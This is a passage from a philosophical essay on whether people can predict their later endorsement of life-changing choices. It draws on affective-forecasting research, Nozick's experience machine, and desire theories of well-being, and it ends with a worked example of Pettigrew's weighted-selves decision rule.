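Gilbert and colleagues had considered a similar objection in 1998. They replied that if people forget how rarely they will think about the event, they are making a real mistake, not one created by the question. This seems right for a woman who is deciding whether to marry and wants to know how happy she will be on an ordinary Tuesday. But if she wants to know whether she will endorse having married, her feelings about the event are more relevant, because endorsement is an attitude towards the change itself. People may therefore be better at predicting later endorsement than the table suggests, though these experiments can't establish that because they measured feelings, not preferences.

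Wilson and Gilbert defended the original finding in *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013). They objected that Levine and colleagues had left out many studies that contradicted their claim, miscoded some of those they included and merged conditions that were meant to have opposite effects. Levine and colleagues replied in *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive* that the pattern stayed the same when they made the recommended exclusions and changes. The dispute is mostly about how well people predict the initial strength of a feeling. In a decision that someone will live with for decades, how long a feeling lasts matters most, and Wilson and Gilbert say their critics allow that people may overestimate this.

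### What healthy people expect of illness

Illness provides a harder test, because the change is large and lasting. Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005), in *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*, studied 49 people with kidney failure who needed a machine to filter their blood three times a week. They matched each patient with a healthy person of the same race and sex and similar age and education. For a week, everyone carried a handheld computer that beeped at random moments, when they recorded their mood on a scale from −2 (very unpleasant) to 2 (very pleasant).

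The dialysis patients' average mood was 0.70 and the healthy people's was 0.83, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The study was large enough that it would probably have detected a difference of 0.23. When the healthy people imagined being on dialysis, they predicted an average mood of −0.38. People usually know whether an experience will be pleasant or unpleasant, according to *Biased Affective Forecasting*, a review of this research, but here the healthy people predicted a negative average mood when the patients' was positive.

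The patients also made a mistake, overestimating how good their mood would have been if they had never been ill. They put their average at 1.16, well above what the healthy people recorded. They had adapted to dialysis more than they realised.

Asking the patients for their mood dozens of times in a week makes them less likely to pretend to be happier than they are. *Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility* (Loewenstein and Ubel, 2008) describes a direct test for such pretense. Researchers telephoned people with Parkinson's disease, telling half of them that the call came from their clinic and the other half only that it came from a university. Both groups reported the same satisfaction with their lives.

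Illness might also change what people mean by "very pleasant". To check, Loewenstein and Ubel's team asked people with diabetes or emphysema, and people with neither, to rate 26 other circumstances, including dandruff, a long commute and quadriplegia. The patients used the scale in the same way as the others, but ranked their own illness as less bad, relative to other misfortunes, than people without it did. Another concern is that only 35 per cent of eligible patients agreed to join the dialysis study. But those who declined but filled in a short questionnaire reported an average mood of 0.74, much like the participants.

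Healthy people don't always exaggerate how bad a condition is. In *A Reversal in the Public/Patient Discrepancy*, Damschroder, Muroff and colleagues (2005) found that people with chronic pain rated life with chronic pain lower than people without the condition did. Patients can also be too hopeful. *Anticipated adaptation or scale recalibration?* followed 44 people with spinal cord injuries, who expected their ratings of their own health to rise by 0.16 between the first interview and the third, but the ratings rose by 0.06, which could have been due to chance. So people can't correct their forecasts just by assuming they will adapt better than they think.

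### Content, but not glad

People on dialysis mind being on it a great deal, even if they are nearly as happy as everyone else. Loewenstein and Ubel cite research from the 1970s in which many dialysis patients said they would give up more than half of their remaining years to have working kidneys.

The same team put a similar question to people with a colostomy, an opening in the abdomen through which waste passes into a bag. The patients imagined having ten years to live and said how much of that time they would give up to have normal bowels for the rest. The median answer was 18 months, or 15 per cent, although their moods were similar to other people's. They had adapted to the colostomy but still preferred to be without it. Healthy people who dread dialysis may likewise be right that they would prefer not to need it, even if they overestimate how unhappy it would make them.

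In another of the team's experiments, people came to expect a better life with a disability but did not become much more willing to live with one. The researchers asked them to recall good and bad events in their lives and consider whether their feelings about those events had faded. Afterward, people gave higher ratings to the quality of life with paraplegia or an amputated leg. But when the researchers tried the exercise with a different measure, it made no significant difference to how much life people would give up, or what risk of death they would accept, to avoid such conditions.

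Loewenstein and Ubel conclude that, besides their moods, people care about having meaning in their lives and being able to do many things, including some they may never do. That is plausible, but the dialysis patients also overestimated how happy they would have been in good health, and this mistake may explain some of what they would sacrifice for a cure.

Parenthood may show the opposite pattern. Loewenstein and Ubel mention a study in which people reported being happier while shopping for groceries than while spending time with their children. If most parents still wouldn't undo having had their children, as Harman's argument suggests, they endorse a change that has done little for their average mood. Loewenstein and Ubel say that neither moods nor preferences alone can measure how well people's lives are going. They recommend combining the two in ways that depend on the case, which requires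 a good deal of judgment when the measures conflict.

### People who have lived on both sides

When healthy people and patients disagree about how bad a condition is, either group may be wrong. Healthy people have never had the condition, and patients may have adapted to it or forgotten what health was like. Former patients have experienced both. If healthy people rate the condition low only because they don't know what it is like, former patients should rate it about the same as current patients do.

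In *Misremembering colostomies?*, Smith, Sherriff and colleagues (2006) measured how people value life with a colostomy by asking how much of their life they would give up to avoid it. They surveyed 195 patients, 100 of whom had since had their colostomies reversed, and 567 members of the public. Despite their experience, the former patients valued life with a colostomy much less than current patients did, and about as little as people who had never had one.

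Both groups thought life with normal bowels was better, since the current patients would also have traded time for it, but they disagreed about how much better. The same could happen with a life-changing choice, where everyone might agree that a change has drawbacks and still disagree about whether they are worth accepting.

Smith and colleagues suggest that the former patients relied on a theory of what a colostomy must have done to their lives, rather than on accurate memories. Memory does sometimes fail this way. In *Breast cancer survivors' recollection of their quality of life*, women remembered their earlier condition on seven of ten measures as worse than they had reported at the time. They had rated their physical functioning at 79 out of 100 but later remembered it as 67. But patients in *Agreement between retrospectively and contemporaneously collected patient-reported outcome measures*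 remembered their health before a hip or knee replacement almost exactly as they had reported it. So we can't assume that former patients misremember just because they are looking back on a bad time.

People whose colostomies were later reversed may even be right that their own experience was worse, because temporary colostomies may be harder to get used to. In *Happily Hopeless*, Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009) surveyed 71 people one week, one month and six months after they left hospital with a colostomy or a similar opening from the small bowel. The opening was potentially reversible for 41 of them and permanent for the other 30. Average life satisfaction rose from 4.06 to 4.52 on a seven-point scale in the permanent group. In the reversible group it went from 4.44 to 3.95, although the researchers did not find a reliable decline in their statistical model. The two groups reported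 similar trouble with symptoms.

Only 33 people gave usable answers at both the beginning and the end of the study. The researchers also couldn't assign patients to the groups at random, though whether a surgeon can reverse the operation depends mostly on anatomy. If the result is right, the former patients in the earlier study may have remembered their lives with a colostomy accurately, and the current patients may have been happier partly because more of them had no prospect of a reversal.

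The result also shows that contentment can be a misleading way to compare two options. Almost everyone would choose a temporary colostomy over a permanent one, yet people with the permanent one ended up more satisfied. Smith and colleagues suggest that people put off adapting while they hope for something better. Likewise, someone who sells her house when she emigrates may settle more happily than someone who keeps hers to come back to, even if selling was not the better decision.

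### Underestimating how much one's values will change

People can also mispredict their preferences by assuming they will keep wanting what they want now. In *The End of History Illusion*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) asked thousands of adults either how much their personalities, values and tastes had changed in the past ten years or how much they would change in the next ten. At every age studied, people predicted less change than people ten years older remembered. In one experiment, people said they would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years' time, but only $80 to see the band they had liked best ten years earlier.

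The gap would also appear if people exaggerated how much they had changed, which weakens the comparison. Memory is unreliable here for the same reason it was with the former patients. The groups also grew up in different decades, so the older people may really have changed more than the younger ones will.

Even if the finding is correct, it concerns the amount of change, not its direction. Someone who learns that her values will probably shift more than she expects has a reason to be less confident in her forecast, but she hasn't learned what she will come to value. Few people can foresee the direction as clearly as Pettigrew's Fernando can.

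### Endorsement after opposite outcomes

To find out whether people endorse whatever happens to them, researchers would ideally follow similar people through opposite outcomes and ask about their preferences as well as their moods. The Turnaway Study came fairly close. It followed women in the United States who had an abortion just within their clinic's time limit, and women whose clinics turned them away because they were just past it. Researchers interviewed both groups by telephone every six months for five years.

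*Emotions and decision rightness over five years following an abortion* (Rocca et al., 2020) reports on 667 women who had abortions and were asked whether it had been the right decision for them. A large majority said yes from the start, and an estimated 99 per cent did so after five years. Relief was the emotion the women reported most often.

In *Emotions over five years after denial of abortion in the United States* (2021), Rocca and colleagues asked women who had been refused an abortion whether they still wished they could have had it. About 65 per cent said so a week after the clinic turned them away, about 12 per cent after the birth, and about 4 per cent after five years.

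Fewer than 40% of the women invited took part, and about 40% of those who began had dropped out by the end. If women with regrets were less willing to keep talking about the subject, both sets of figures would be too favourable.

The two questions also differ because a woman who says her abortion was the right decision is judging a choice she made, while a woman who was turned away and no longer wishes for an abortion is expressing a preference about something she didn't choose. She may love her child and be unable to wish for a past without that child, yet still believe that the clinic should not have refused her. Wallace and Harman both allow for this.

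With those reservations, the results look much like the self-confirming pattern, since few women in either group wished for the other outcome after five years. They don't show that each woman would have accepted either outcome, because no woman experienced both. But a woman's prediction that she won't wish things had gone differently would probably come true either way, so she can't use it to judge which outcome would be better for her.

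To learn that, researchers have to compare how the women's lives went, for instance in health and money, and someone then has to judge how much each matters. The women's answers also can't settle the moral dispute about abortion, which depends partly on the status of the fetus and on what a woman is entitled to decide about her own body.

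## What does the experience machine show about later endorsement?

Someone who predicts that she will be content after a real change may be wrong. Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, imagined a device that would make the prediction certain. Scientists stimulate your brain through electrodes while you float in a tank, so that you think and feel you are writing a great novel or making a friend. You choose two years of experiences at a time from a large library based on other people's lives, then spend "ten minutes or ten hours" outside the tank choosing the next two years. While you are inside, you think it is all really happening. Other people can plug in too, so nobody needs you to stay out and look after them.

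Nozick described the machine again in *The Examined Life* (1989). This time he asked whether you would enter it for the rest of your life, and he specified that you would forget having entered, so that knowing your pleasures were artificial couldn't spoil them. He thought most people would refuse, because they care about more than how their lives feel from the inside.

### The argument against hedonism

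Bramble (2016), in *The Experience Machine*, sets out Nozick's argument like this:

1. Entering the machine would not be best for a person.
2. If hedonism is true, entering the machine would be best for her.
3. So hedonism is false.

The second premise assumes that the machine would give her a better balance of pleasure over pain than any life she could have outside.

Nozick gives three reasons for staying out of the machine. People want to do things, not just experience doing them. They want to be a certain kind of person, and someone who has floated in a tank for years is not brave, kind or witty. They also want contact with a reality deeper than anything people can build. To supply some of what is missing, he then imagines a transformation machine, which would turn you into the sort of person you would like to be, and a result machine, which would produce in the world whatever you would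 have achieved. He thinks people would still object that these machines were living their lives for them.

On Bramble's reading, Nozick doesn't need these reasons to establish the first premise, because he expects readers to find it obvious. His question about what they would choose is only meant to bring out that intuition.

Some hedonists try to explain the intuition away. Bramble discusses Matthew Silverstein, who argues that wanting contact with reality usually makes people happier, so the desire grows stronger and then shapes their judgments about what is good for them. Roger Crisp suggests that early humans who valued honesty and real accomplishment were more likely to survive and have children. If either is right, people might find the first premise convincing even if it were false. Bramble asks which intuitions about well-being would survive this kind of explanation. Hedonists need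 the intuition that pleasure is good, which presumably has an evolutionary history too.

### Four ways of approving

Suppose a woman has always wanted to write a great novel and is considering entering the machine to experience writing one. She knows she will be content there. Whether that is a reason to enter depends on what she will know then and how she will have come to approve of her choice.

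If she never learns where she is, she can't be glad she entered the machine, because she doesn't know that she did. She will be glad about the novel she believes she wrote. If someone at a simulated dinner party asked whether she would enter an experience machine, she would probably say no, for the same reasons she would give today. So she can correctly predict that she'll be happy in the machine, but not that she'll be glad she entered it.

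Even her gladness about the novel depends on a mistake. In *The Examined Life*, Nozick describes a man whose critics and friends only pretend to admire his work and whose partner is secretly unfaithful. He is happy because he thinks the admiration and love are real, and he wants them to be real. The novelist likewise wants her novel to be real. Her false belief undermines her contentment as evidence, as it did for Harman's explorer, who wrongly thought she had made an important discovery. Her contentment also fails the likelihood test, since the machine would make her just as content if going in had been a terrible mistake.

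Suppose someone tells her the truth while she is inside, and she wants to stay. This approval is harder to dismiss, because it doesn't rest on a false belief about the machine, and she might well have asked to leave. It is some evidence that life inside suits her. But by now her career and all her friends are in the machine. Attachment to them could make her want to stay even if her life would have been better had she never gone in, and attachment is one of Harman's defeaters.

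She would also have trouble staying in the machine on these terms. In the version in *Thought experiment 8* (Edmonds, 2025), an advertising break jolts you out of the machine. You can go back, with the interruption wiped from your memory, or stay out and be less happy. Someone who goes back approves of the machine knowing what it is, but only until the break ends, when she forgets it and is again pleased about a novel that doesn't exist.

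In Nozick's first version, a user leaves the tank for a break after two years. Her judgement then would be better evidence, because she knows about the tank and has lived both inside and outside it. (Nozick doesn't say how much of the programme she remembers, and without those memories she would be little better informed than a newcomer.) If she signs up for another two years, that is evidence in the machine's favour. But she could choose this without being glad about the last two years. While she was in the tank, her friends got used to her absence and her real work came to nothing, so going back might now be her best option even if she should never have gone in. To find out whether she endorses having entered, we would have to ask whether she would rather have spent those two years outside. If she said yes, that would be strong evidence against the machine, because it had given her every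 experience she asked for.

Finally, suppose technicians alter her values before she enters, so that she cares only about her experiences. She can then know all about the tank and still be glad she went in. But like the pill that made someone rate a job at 10, the alteration would have made her approve whether or not entering was good for her. Her approval is therefore no evidence that she chose well, though some desire theorists may think that satisfying her new preference benefits her. A woman who has always cared only about experiences doesn't need a forecast of her later approval, because her present preferences already favour going in.

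### What the forecast means to each theory

A hedonist will usually advise the novelist to enter, because on this view her pleasure is itself the benefit, not a sign of some further one. It doesn't matter whether she would approve of having entered. If she enjoys herself as much without knowing about the tank as she would with altered values, she does equally well either way. Not every hedonist has to accept this. Bramble describes Fred Feldman's version of hedonism, on which pleasure adds more to a person's life when she takes pleasure in something true, so the novelist's delight in her imaginary book would count for less.

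Desire theorists will advise most people to stay out of the machine. The novelist wants to write a novel, and inside she won't write one. Outside, contentment is a fairly good sign that people are getting what they want, because they often notice when they aren't. The machine breaks that connection by making her *believe* she has what she wants.

However, a desire theorist has to recommend the machine to someone who wants only pleasant experiences. Bramble thinks such people would still be missing something, so he counts the machine as an objection to desire theories as well as to hedonism. Nozick held a similar view, writing in 1989 that connection with reality is important "whether or not we desire it". A desire theorist can reply that this assumes an objective theory, and people who don't share Bramble's intuition have been given no other reason to agree with him.

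On an objective theory, the novelist would lose real friendship, knowledge and achievement, however she felt about it. Her approval could be evidence that she was doing well only if it depended on whether she had these goods. But she can't tell that they are missing until she learns the truth, and if her values have been altered, she can tell but doesn't mind. An objective theorist may still recommend the machine to someone whose real life would be unbearable. Nozick set such cases aside because he was asking whether life in the machine could be the best life, not whether it would be better than torture.

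### Would people go in, and would they come out?

To test Nozick's prediction, Weijers gave the original scenario to 79 first-year students, and 66 of them (84 per cent) chose reality (*Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, 2013). According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, about a third of those who refused ignored some part of the scenario, for example by worrying that the machine would break down. Another 9 per cent gave reasons a hedonist could accept, such as that coming out every two years would be depressing.

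People answer differently when they imagine that they are already in the experience machine. In *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?* (2010), de Brigard asked students to imagine learning this and being able to leave, with 24 students answering each version of the question. The Chronicle of Higher Education reported that 54 per cent wanted to return to reality when they were told nothing about their real lives. Only 13 per cent did when told that their real lives were in a maximum-security prison, and 50 per cent did when told that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives only the 13 per cent figure and doesn't mention the prison, which makes the difference look much larger than it was.

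De Brigard's explanation is status quo bias, an irrational tendency to prefer things as they are. He concludes that people's reluctance to enter Nozick's machine is no evidence that they value being in touch with reality. If the bias is real, it weakens any evidence about which life is better, whether that evidence comes from refusing to enter the machine or refusing to leave it, because someone who would keep whatever life she had would do both. Similarly, a woman who predicts that she would want to stay in the machine may only be predicting that she would want to stay where she was.

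A rough calculation suggests that status quo bias doesn't make these choices worthless, because most people could value reality even if the bias is strong. In Weijers's test, 84 per cent of people chose reality, compared with 54 per cent in de Brigard's version without details. If some people always keep the life they have and everyone else chooses on the merits, the first group would be 30 per cent of people, which is the difference between the two results. Among the other 70 per cent, about three out of four (54 out of 70) would choose reality in both tests. The exact figure isn't very reliable, because the tests used different students and different wording, and 24 is a small sample.

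People may also have good reasons for staying where they are. Basil Smith has argued that leaving a familiar life means losing the people in it, and *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers 2018) tested how much this matters. Weijers offered 140 people recruited online a permanent place in a machine, and 42 per cent said that accepting would be best for them. Another 101 people read that their family and friends had all gone into their own machines and were out of reach, and 68 per cent of them said they should accept. So much of what these people valued about reality was the company of family and friends. For someone already inside a machine, attachments of the same kind could be a reason to stay.

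### Removing the bias

Weijers had earlier tried to design a fairer test. His participants advised a stranger, Boris, who has just learned that he has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality. Nearly all of his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine, and he must choose one of the two lives permanently. Rowland reports in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (2017) that 54.5 per cent of 82 students said Boris should choose the machine. Weijers attributes about 12 points of the increase over Nozick's version to neutralising the status quo, 12 to choosing for a stranger and 16 to removing other distractions. He concluded that the fairer scenario provides no strong evidence for or against theories like hedonism.

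I think the result is worse for hedonism than that. Nearly half of the students recommended the less enjoyable life, although Weijers asked what was best for Boris himself. The others may not have been hedonists either. Rowland points out that someone can value both reality and pleasure, and think that this much extra pleasure outweighs the loss of reality. De Brigard's results fit this view, since far more students preferred the machine to a real life in prison than to one in Monaco.

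Rowland therefore changed the story so that Boris would be equally happy in either life. Of 81 people recruited online, 73 said he should choose reality. Seven of the other eight had apparently ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

The survey didn't let people answer that the choice made no difference, which is what a hedonist would say. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a severe flaw. Rowland replies that participants also explained their answers, and only one of the 73 said the choice made no difference.

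Another objection, which Weijers calls the freebie problem, is harder to answer. Boris gives up nothing by choosing reality, so even someone who is almost sure that only experiences matter should tell him to choose it. Geist (2024) models this in *Is The Experience Machine Fatal to a Utilitarian Conception of Justice?* If *x* is the value of Boris's experiences, *y* is the value that reality would add if it matters, and *p* is the probability that only experiences matter, then the machine is worth *x* and reality is worth *x* + (1 − *p*)*y*. Someone who is 95 per cent sure that only experiences matter, and who puts *y* at 20, should expect reality to be worth 1 more than the machine (0.05 × 20). However, most of Rowland's participants wrote that reality matters in itself, which they probably would not have written if they were only hedging.

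Hindriks and Douven replaced the machine with a pill. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that 29 per cent of people chose pleasure with the machine and 53 per cent with the pill. It warns against comparing the two, because the pill changes how people feel but not how they perceive the world. For the same reason, the pill is closer to an ordinary case of "I'll be glad I did it". Someone who takes it can remember taking it, keep her real friends and sincerely approve of her decision. But if the pill makes her pleased with whatever happens, her approval still fails the likelihood test.

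Löhr tested whether philosophers' judgments about the machine are more reliable than those of students and online volunteers, and found that philosophers were only slightly more consistent across different versions of the story. Among those who chose reality, 46 per cent of philosophers and 39 per cent of other people gave reasons that ignored the scenario or added something to it. One philosopher objected that his girlfriend would be sad. Philosophers may also have been influenced by the arguments against entering the machine in the many textbooks they have read.

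In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), De Brigard suggests that risk aversion may also make people reluctant to enter the machine. He points to Second Life, an online virtual world where some users find meaning and fulfilment. Unlike Nozick's novelist, these users know where they are, and they can log off and compare it with life offline. If they say they are glad they joined, their approval is better evidence than hers, though it concerns a world full of other real people.

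## When earlier and later preferences conflict, which decide?

According to desire theories, wanting something helps make it good for you to get it. So even when a woman's later approval is no evidence that she chose well, it may still be good for her to get what she has come to want. But the preferences she had before the change count for the same reason, and when the two sets conflict, a desire theorist has to say which one decides.

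### Creating a desire in order to satisfy it

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines offering to improve your life by injecting you with an addictive drug. The injection is neither pleasant nor painful, but you will wake each morning with an extremely strong desire for another. The desire would become very painful if you had to wait more than an hour, but Parfit will give you as much of the drug as you need. The rest of your life will go on as it does now.

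If a theory adds up satisfied desires and gives stronger ones more weight, it implies that Parfit makes you better off by addicting you to the drug. You would rather not be an addict and may always regret becoming one, but that preference could be much weaker than the desire you satisfy every morning. Even if it counts for 500 against the drug and each injection counts for only 5 in its favour, the injections will have made up for the addiction after 100 days, and each later injection will leave you better off. Hardly anyone would accept the offer on those grounds.

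The example separates two things a desire theorist might value. If he values satisfied desires themselves, every new desire is a chance to benefit someone, and the drug provides one a day. He might instead value the things people desire. If a woman wants to play the cello well, then playing well is good for her. But she has no reason to acquire more desires just to satisfy them, as she has no reason to give herself a headache just to relieve it with aspirin. On this view, someone who doesn't want the injections misses nothing by going without them.

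Someone deciding whether to emigrate faces the same question. Life abroad will give her new desires, such as wanting to be witty in her second language, and may satisfy most of them. If satisfying a desire is valuable in itself, she can count satisfying these as a benefit before she has them. If only the things desired are valuable, she needs some other reason to care about being witty, such as the friends it would bring her.

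### Is being glad itself a benefit?

Later endorsement is an unusual desire because it is about the past. Philosophers disagree about whether satisfying a desire can benefit someone if what she wants happened before she wanted it. Choo (2025), in *Desire Satisfaction and Temporal Well-Being*, argues that it can. In Choo's example, Helen sang karaoke as a student and didn't care how well she sang. At fifty she takes up singing seriously, looks at old photographs and wants it to be true that she sang well then. If she did, Choo thinks, that is good for her at fifty, even though she never finds out. Choo also compares two possible worlds in which Helen sang equally well, and judges her better off in the one where she later wants to have sung well. Choo concludes that the benefit doesn't come from whatever singing well did for her at the time.

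If this is right, a woman who emigrates and comes to prefer having emigrated benefits from that preference for as long as she has it. On a rival view called concurrentism, a desire benefits someone only if she has it at the time she gets what she wants. The emigrant could still benefit from satisfying her current desires about her work and her neighbours, but her preference for having moved would add no benefit.

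Choo's view makes some benefits too easy to get. If wanting to have sung well makes Helen's life better, then wanting to have worn exactly the clothes she wore should make it better too. Choo says we can read the case as one in which a rational adult forms the desire under ideal conditions. As with the runner, that restriction wouldn't exclude an emigrant who slowly and sanely comes to approve of her move. But if her choice is self-confirming, staying at home would bring her the same kind of benefit.

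### Replacing the preferences someone already has

Parfit suggested that a desire theory could avoid the conclusion about the drug by counting only global preferences, which are about your whole life or a large part of it considered as a whole. You prefer a life without the addiction, so on this version of the theory the drug is bad for you, however many mornings it satisfies your desire for it.

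This works as long as the drug leaves your global preferences alone. Strohmaier and Messerli note in *Preference Change* (2023) that people can reverse existing preferences as well as acquire new ones. Richard Arneson imagines a pill that replaces nearly all his preferences. He is married, devoted to his family and friends, and dedicated to philosophy and mountain biking. After taking the pill, he would want only casual sex, sectarian sermons, mindless work and television, and he would satisfy more of his desires over his lifetime than he would have without it. The pill could also change his views about what makes a good life overall. John Rawls worried that theories favouring such a pill turn us into "bare persons", ready to give up any loyalty for greater overall satisfaction.

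There is a good argument that the preferences the pill would create should not outweigh those they replace. If Arneson refuses the pill, he will never have the preferences that favour taking it, so refusing won't frustrate them, whereas taking it means abandoning people and projects he already cares about. The underlying idea is that satisfying people's preferences matters, but creating new preferences that are easy to satisfy does not. This resembles Jan Narveson's view in population ethics that we should make people happy but needn't make happy people.

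One reply is that people often go wrong by ignoring what they will want later, as a man of twenty-five does when he saves nothing for retirement. But he will want money at seventy whether or not he saves, whereas Arneson will want a life of television only if he takes the pill.

A better reply is that we approve of some replacements. Parents encourage children to develop new interests, and few people regret outgrowing the first person they fell in love with. A defender of the argument can say that these changes serve preferences people already have, or reveal existing dispositions. A child who has never touched a piano may already be disposed to enjoy music, and wants not to be bored. This explains a good deal, but "disposition" has to be defined narrowly enough to exclude the effect of Arneson's pill, since his brain is also disposed to enjoy television once he has swallowed it.

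The argument also needs a rule for when someone must have a preference for it to count. Suppose Arneson is about to swallow the pill by accident, thinking it is a sweet. We should obviously stop him. But if we consult the preferences he will have if we do nothing, the pill will have caused them, and they will favour letting him eat it. If we consult only the preferences he has now, we ignore changes that will happen anyway, such as those of old age. We can avoid both problems by counting the preferences a person already has and those he will have whatever anyone does. Arneson's love for his family then counts against the pill, and a young man's future need for money counts in favour of saving.

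This rule is less helpful to someone deciding whether to become a parent. Whether she later has a parent's preferences or those of a contented childless person depends on her choice, so neither set counts under the rule. She can use only her present preferences to decide.

A less strict view would let new preferences outweigh old ones only if the gain was large enough. One possible defence is that the more a change alters what a person cares about, the less of the later benefit goes to *him*. Dale Dorsey, writing on preferences and prudential reasons, suggests a different reason to resist such changes, which is that a person may owe it to himself, or to his attachments, to honour them. Arneson could then have a reason to refuse the pill regardless of how satisfied he would be. Neither idea makes replacement always wrong. Many people would gladly lose a desire they can never satisfy, and their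 present preferences already favour losing it.

### Preferences that shrink to fit

People's desires also adjust without a pill. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster argued that people form adaptive preferences without noticing. He distinguished this from character planning, in which people deliberately train themselves to want different things. A Stoic who sets out to care less about money has chosen his aim and can judge whether reaching it was worthwhile, whereas the fox who calls the grapes sour has only avoided disappointment.

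Adaptive preferences are awkward for anyone who thinks satisfying desires is good in itself, because reducing what a person wants can leave a larger share of their desires satisfied. For example, a government could close the universities and wait until nobody wanted to study. Elster asked why satisfying wants should be a standard of justice when a lack of options may already have shaped those wants.

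It doesn't follow that satisfying an adaptive preference is bad for the person who has it. Rosa Terlazzo argues that the same adaptive preference can be good for someone from one point in time and bad for her from another. Imagine a woman who once hoped to be an engineer, but whose town offered women no such work. Over the years she came to prefer running a household and no longer has any interest in engineering. Given who she is now, her life at home may suit her better than an engineer's life would. But it would have been better for the girl she used to be if her preferences had developed in a different direction. (Critics still have to show that a preference is adaptive before they discount it, as Barnes insists about disabled people's contentment.)

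Terlazzo's view explains why we can object to what happened to this woman without telling her she is wrong about her life. It also means that someone who foresees such a change will find it bad by her present preferences and good by her later ones.

### Going by one set alone

Perhaps she should go by what she wants now. Parfit described a young Russian nobleman who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that only his wife can revoke, and he makes her promise not to revoke it even if he later asks her to. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should not think of the man who asks as her husband. In middle age, he asks her to revoke the document.

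Many readers sympathise with the young nobleman, and Pettigrew modelled Fernando and his pension on him. But a desire theorist could not easily defend the nobleman's plan by saying that it would benefit him. Choo describes Gary, who at twenty-one longs to live in Japan and joins a Japanese company in the hope of being sent there. By thirty, when the company posts him there, he no longer cares either way. Choo thinks that getting what he used to want does Gary no good. One explanation is that Gary only ever wanted to live in Japan if he still wanted to when the time came. The nobleman's desire has no such condition, since he wants the peasants to have the land even if he later wants it for himself. But he wants this for their sake, so his case supports letting present preferences decide what someone *should* do more than it supports letting them decide what is good for that person.

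The rule looks much worse when a person is careless about their future. Shemmer (2020), in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, describes a young climber who jumps between rocks at the edge of a cliff without a rope. If he fell, he might spend the rest of his life disabled and cursing his younger self. He knows this and doesn't care. If only present desires can give people reasons, he seems to have no reason to be careful.

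David Sobel, who also thinks that reasons come from desires, avoids this result by proposing that future reasons transfer to the present. If the climber will have a reason to want an unbroken back, he has a reason now to protect it. Sobel argues that a person exists through time, so her later concerns are as much hers as her present ones. Shemmer replies that this doesn't follow. My birthday in ten years will be my birthday, but that doesn't mean I should celebrate it today. He also asks us to imagine a man who expects to lose all his intellectual interests and devote himself to making money, a life the man doesn't think is wrong but finds unattractive. On Sobel's principle, the man should start helping his future self get rich.

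Shemmer thinks future reasons have authority over us only sometimes. People are often mistaken about what they care about now, so they can be justified in adopting a stable policy of taking certain future concerns seriously. A young climber, for example, may care about his body more than he realises. This is plausible for most young climbers, but it gives no reason for such a policy to one who has carefully examined what he cares about and really doesn't care about his body. Shemmer accepts that the answer varies from person to person.

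Letting later preferences alone decide would avoid recklessness, but it would also favor taking Arneson's pill and setting aside the nobleman's plan. It can even favor a life that suits someone badly now. One of Pettigrew's characters, Aneri, must choose between training as a police officer and working in conservation. Conservation leaves some room for self-direction, which suits her. Policing leaves very little, and she would find it frustrating at first. But people's values tend to adjust to their jobs, and she expects that she would come to value conformity more as an officer. Policing would then fit her new values very slightly better than conservation fits her current ones. If only her later values count, that slight advantage decides the matter, even though it exists only because the job would have changed her values to fit it.

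### Counting every self

Pettigrew gives weight to both earlier and later preferences. In a 2021 summary of his theory, he describes a person as a collective of her past, present and future selves. Her current self makes decisions for the collective until a later self takes over. Because those decisions affect her future selves, her current self owes their values some weight, though it may give its own a little more. It may also owe something to past selves whose sacrifices put it where it is. It could owe them this even if satisfying a desire she has abandoned would benefit no one.

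Under the rule, a person first takes each way her life might go, multiplies the utility that each self in that life assigns to it by that self's weight, and adds up the results. The weights must sum to 1. Then, for each option, she averages these totals using her present credences about how her life would go if she chose it, and picks the option with the highest average. Pettigrew sees no need to combine past and future credences as well, because a rational person's present credences already take account of what she expects to learn.

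Consider a woman who would now much rather stay childless but expects to love being a parent if she becomes one. (The numbers are illustrative.)

| Self | Rating of parenthood | Rating of childlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Present self | 2 | 8 |
| Later self, if she has a child | 9 | Not used |
| Later self, if she doesn't | Not used | 8 |

If the present self has weight *w*, the later self has weight 1 − *w*, and the two options score:

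Parenthood: 2*w* + 9(1 − *w*) = 9 − 7*w*

Childlessness: 8*w* + 8(1 − *w*) = 8

Parenthood wins only if 9 − 7*w* is greater than 8, which means *w* must be less than 1/7. At equal weights it scores 5.5 and loses, because the present self dislikes it so much, whereas both selves in the childless life are content.

Uncertainty makes parenthood harder to justify. Suppose there is a one in five chance that her values won't adjust and she will rate being a parent only 3. Her expected later rating of parenthood falls to 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 3 = 7.8. Parenthood is then the worse choice even if her present self's ratings get no weight.

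The table leaves out the later parent's rating of childlessness because the rule doesn't use it. Parenthood scores the same whether she rates childlessness at 1 and is overwhelmingly glad she had her child, or rates it at 10 and wishes she hadn't. The prediction "I'll be glad I did it" therefore plays no direct part in Pettigrew's theory. The useful prediction is how highly she will value the life she has, which is also what matters in Bykvist's account of prudence.

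The theory uses that forecast, so it lets created preferences count. Suppose Arneson now rates the life of television at 1, would rate it at 10 after taking the pill, and would rate his existing life at 8 throughout. The pill scores 10 − 9*w* against 8, so it wins if *w* is less than 2/9. Parenthood needed a smaller *w* to win. Someone who thinks created preferences should never outweigh those they replace will see this as an objection to the whole approach. Pettigrew can reply that a large enough weight on the present self rules out the pill, but the same weight would also rule out parenthood for this woman.

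### Do the numbers mean the same thing?

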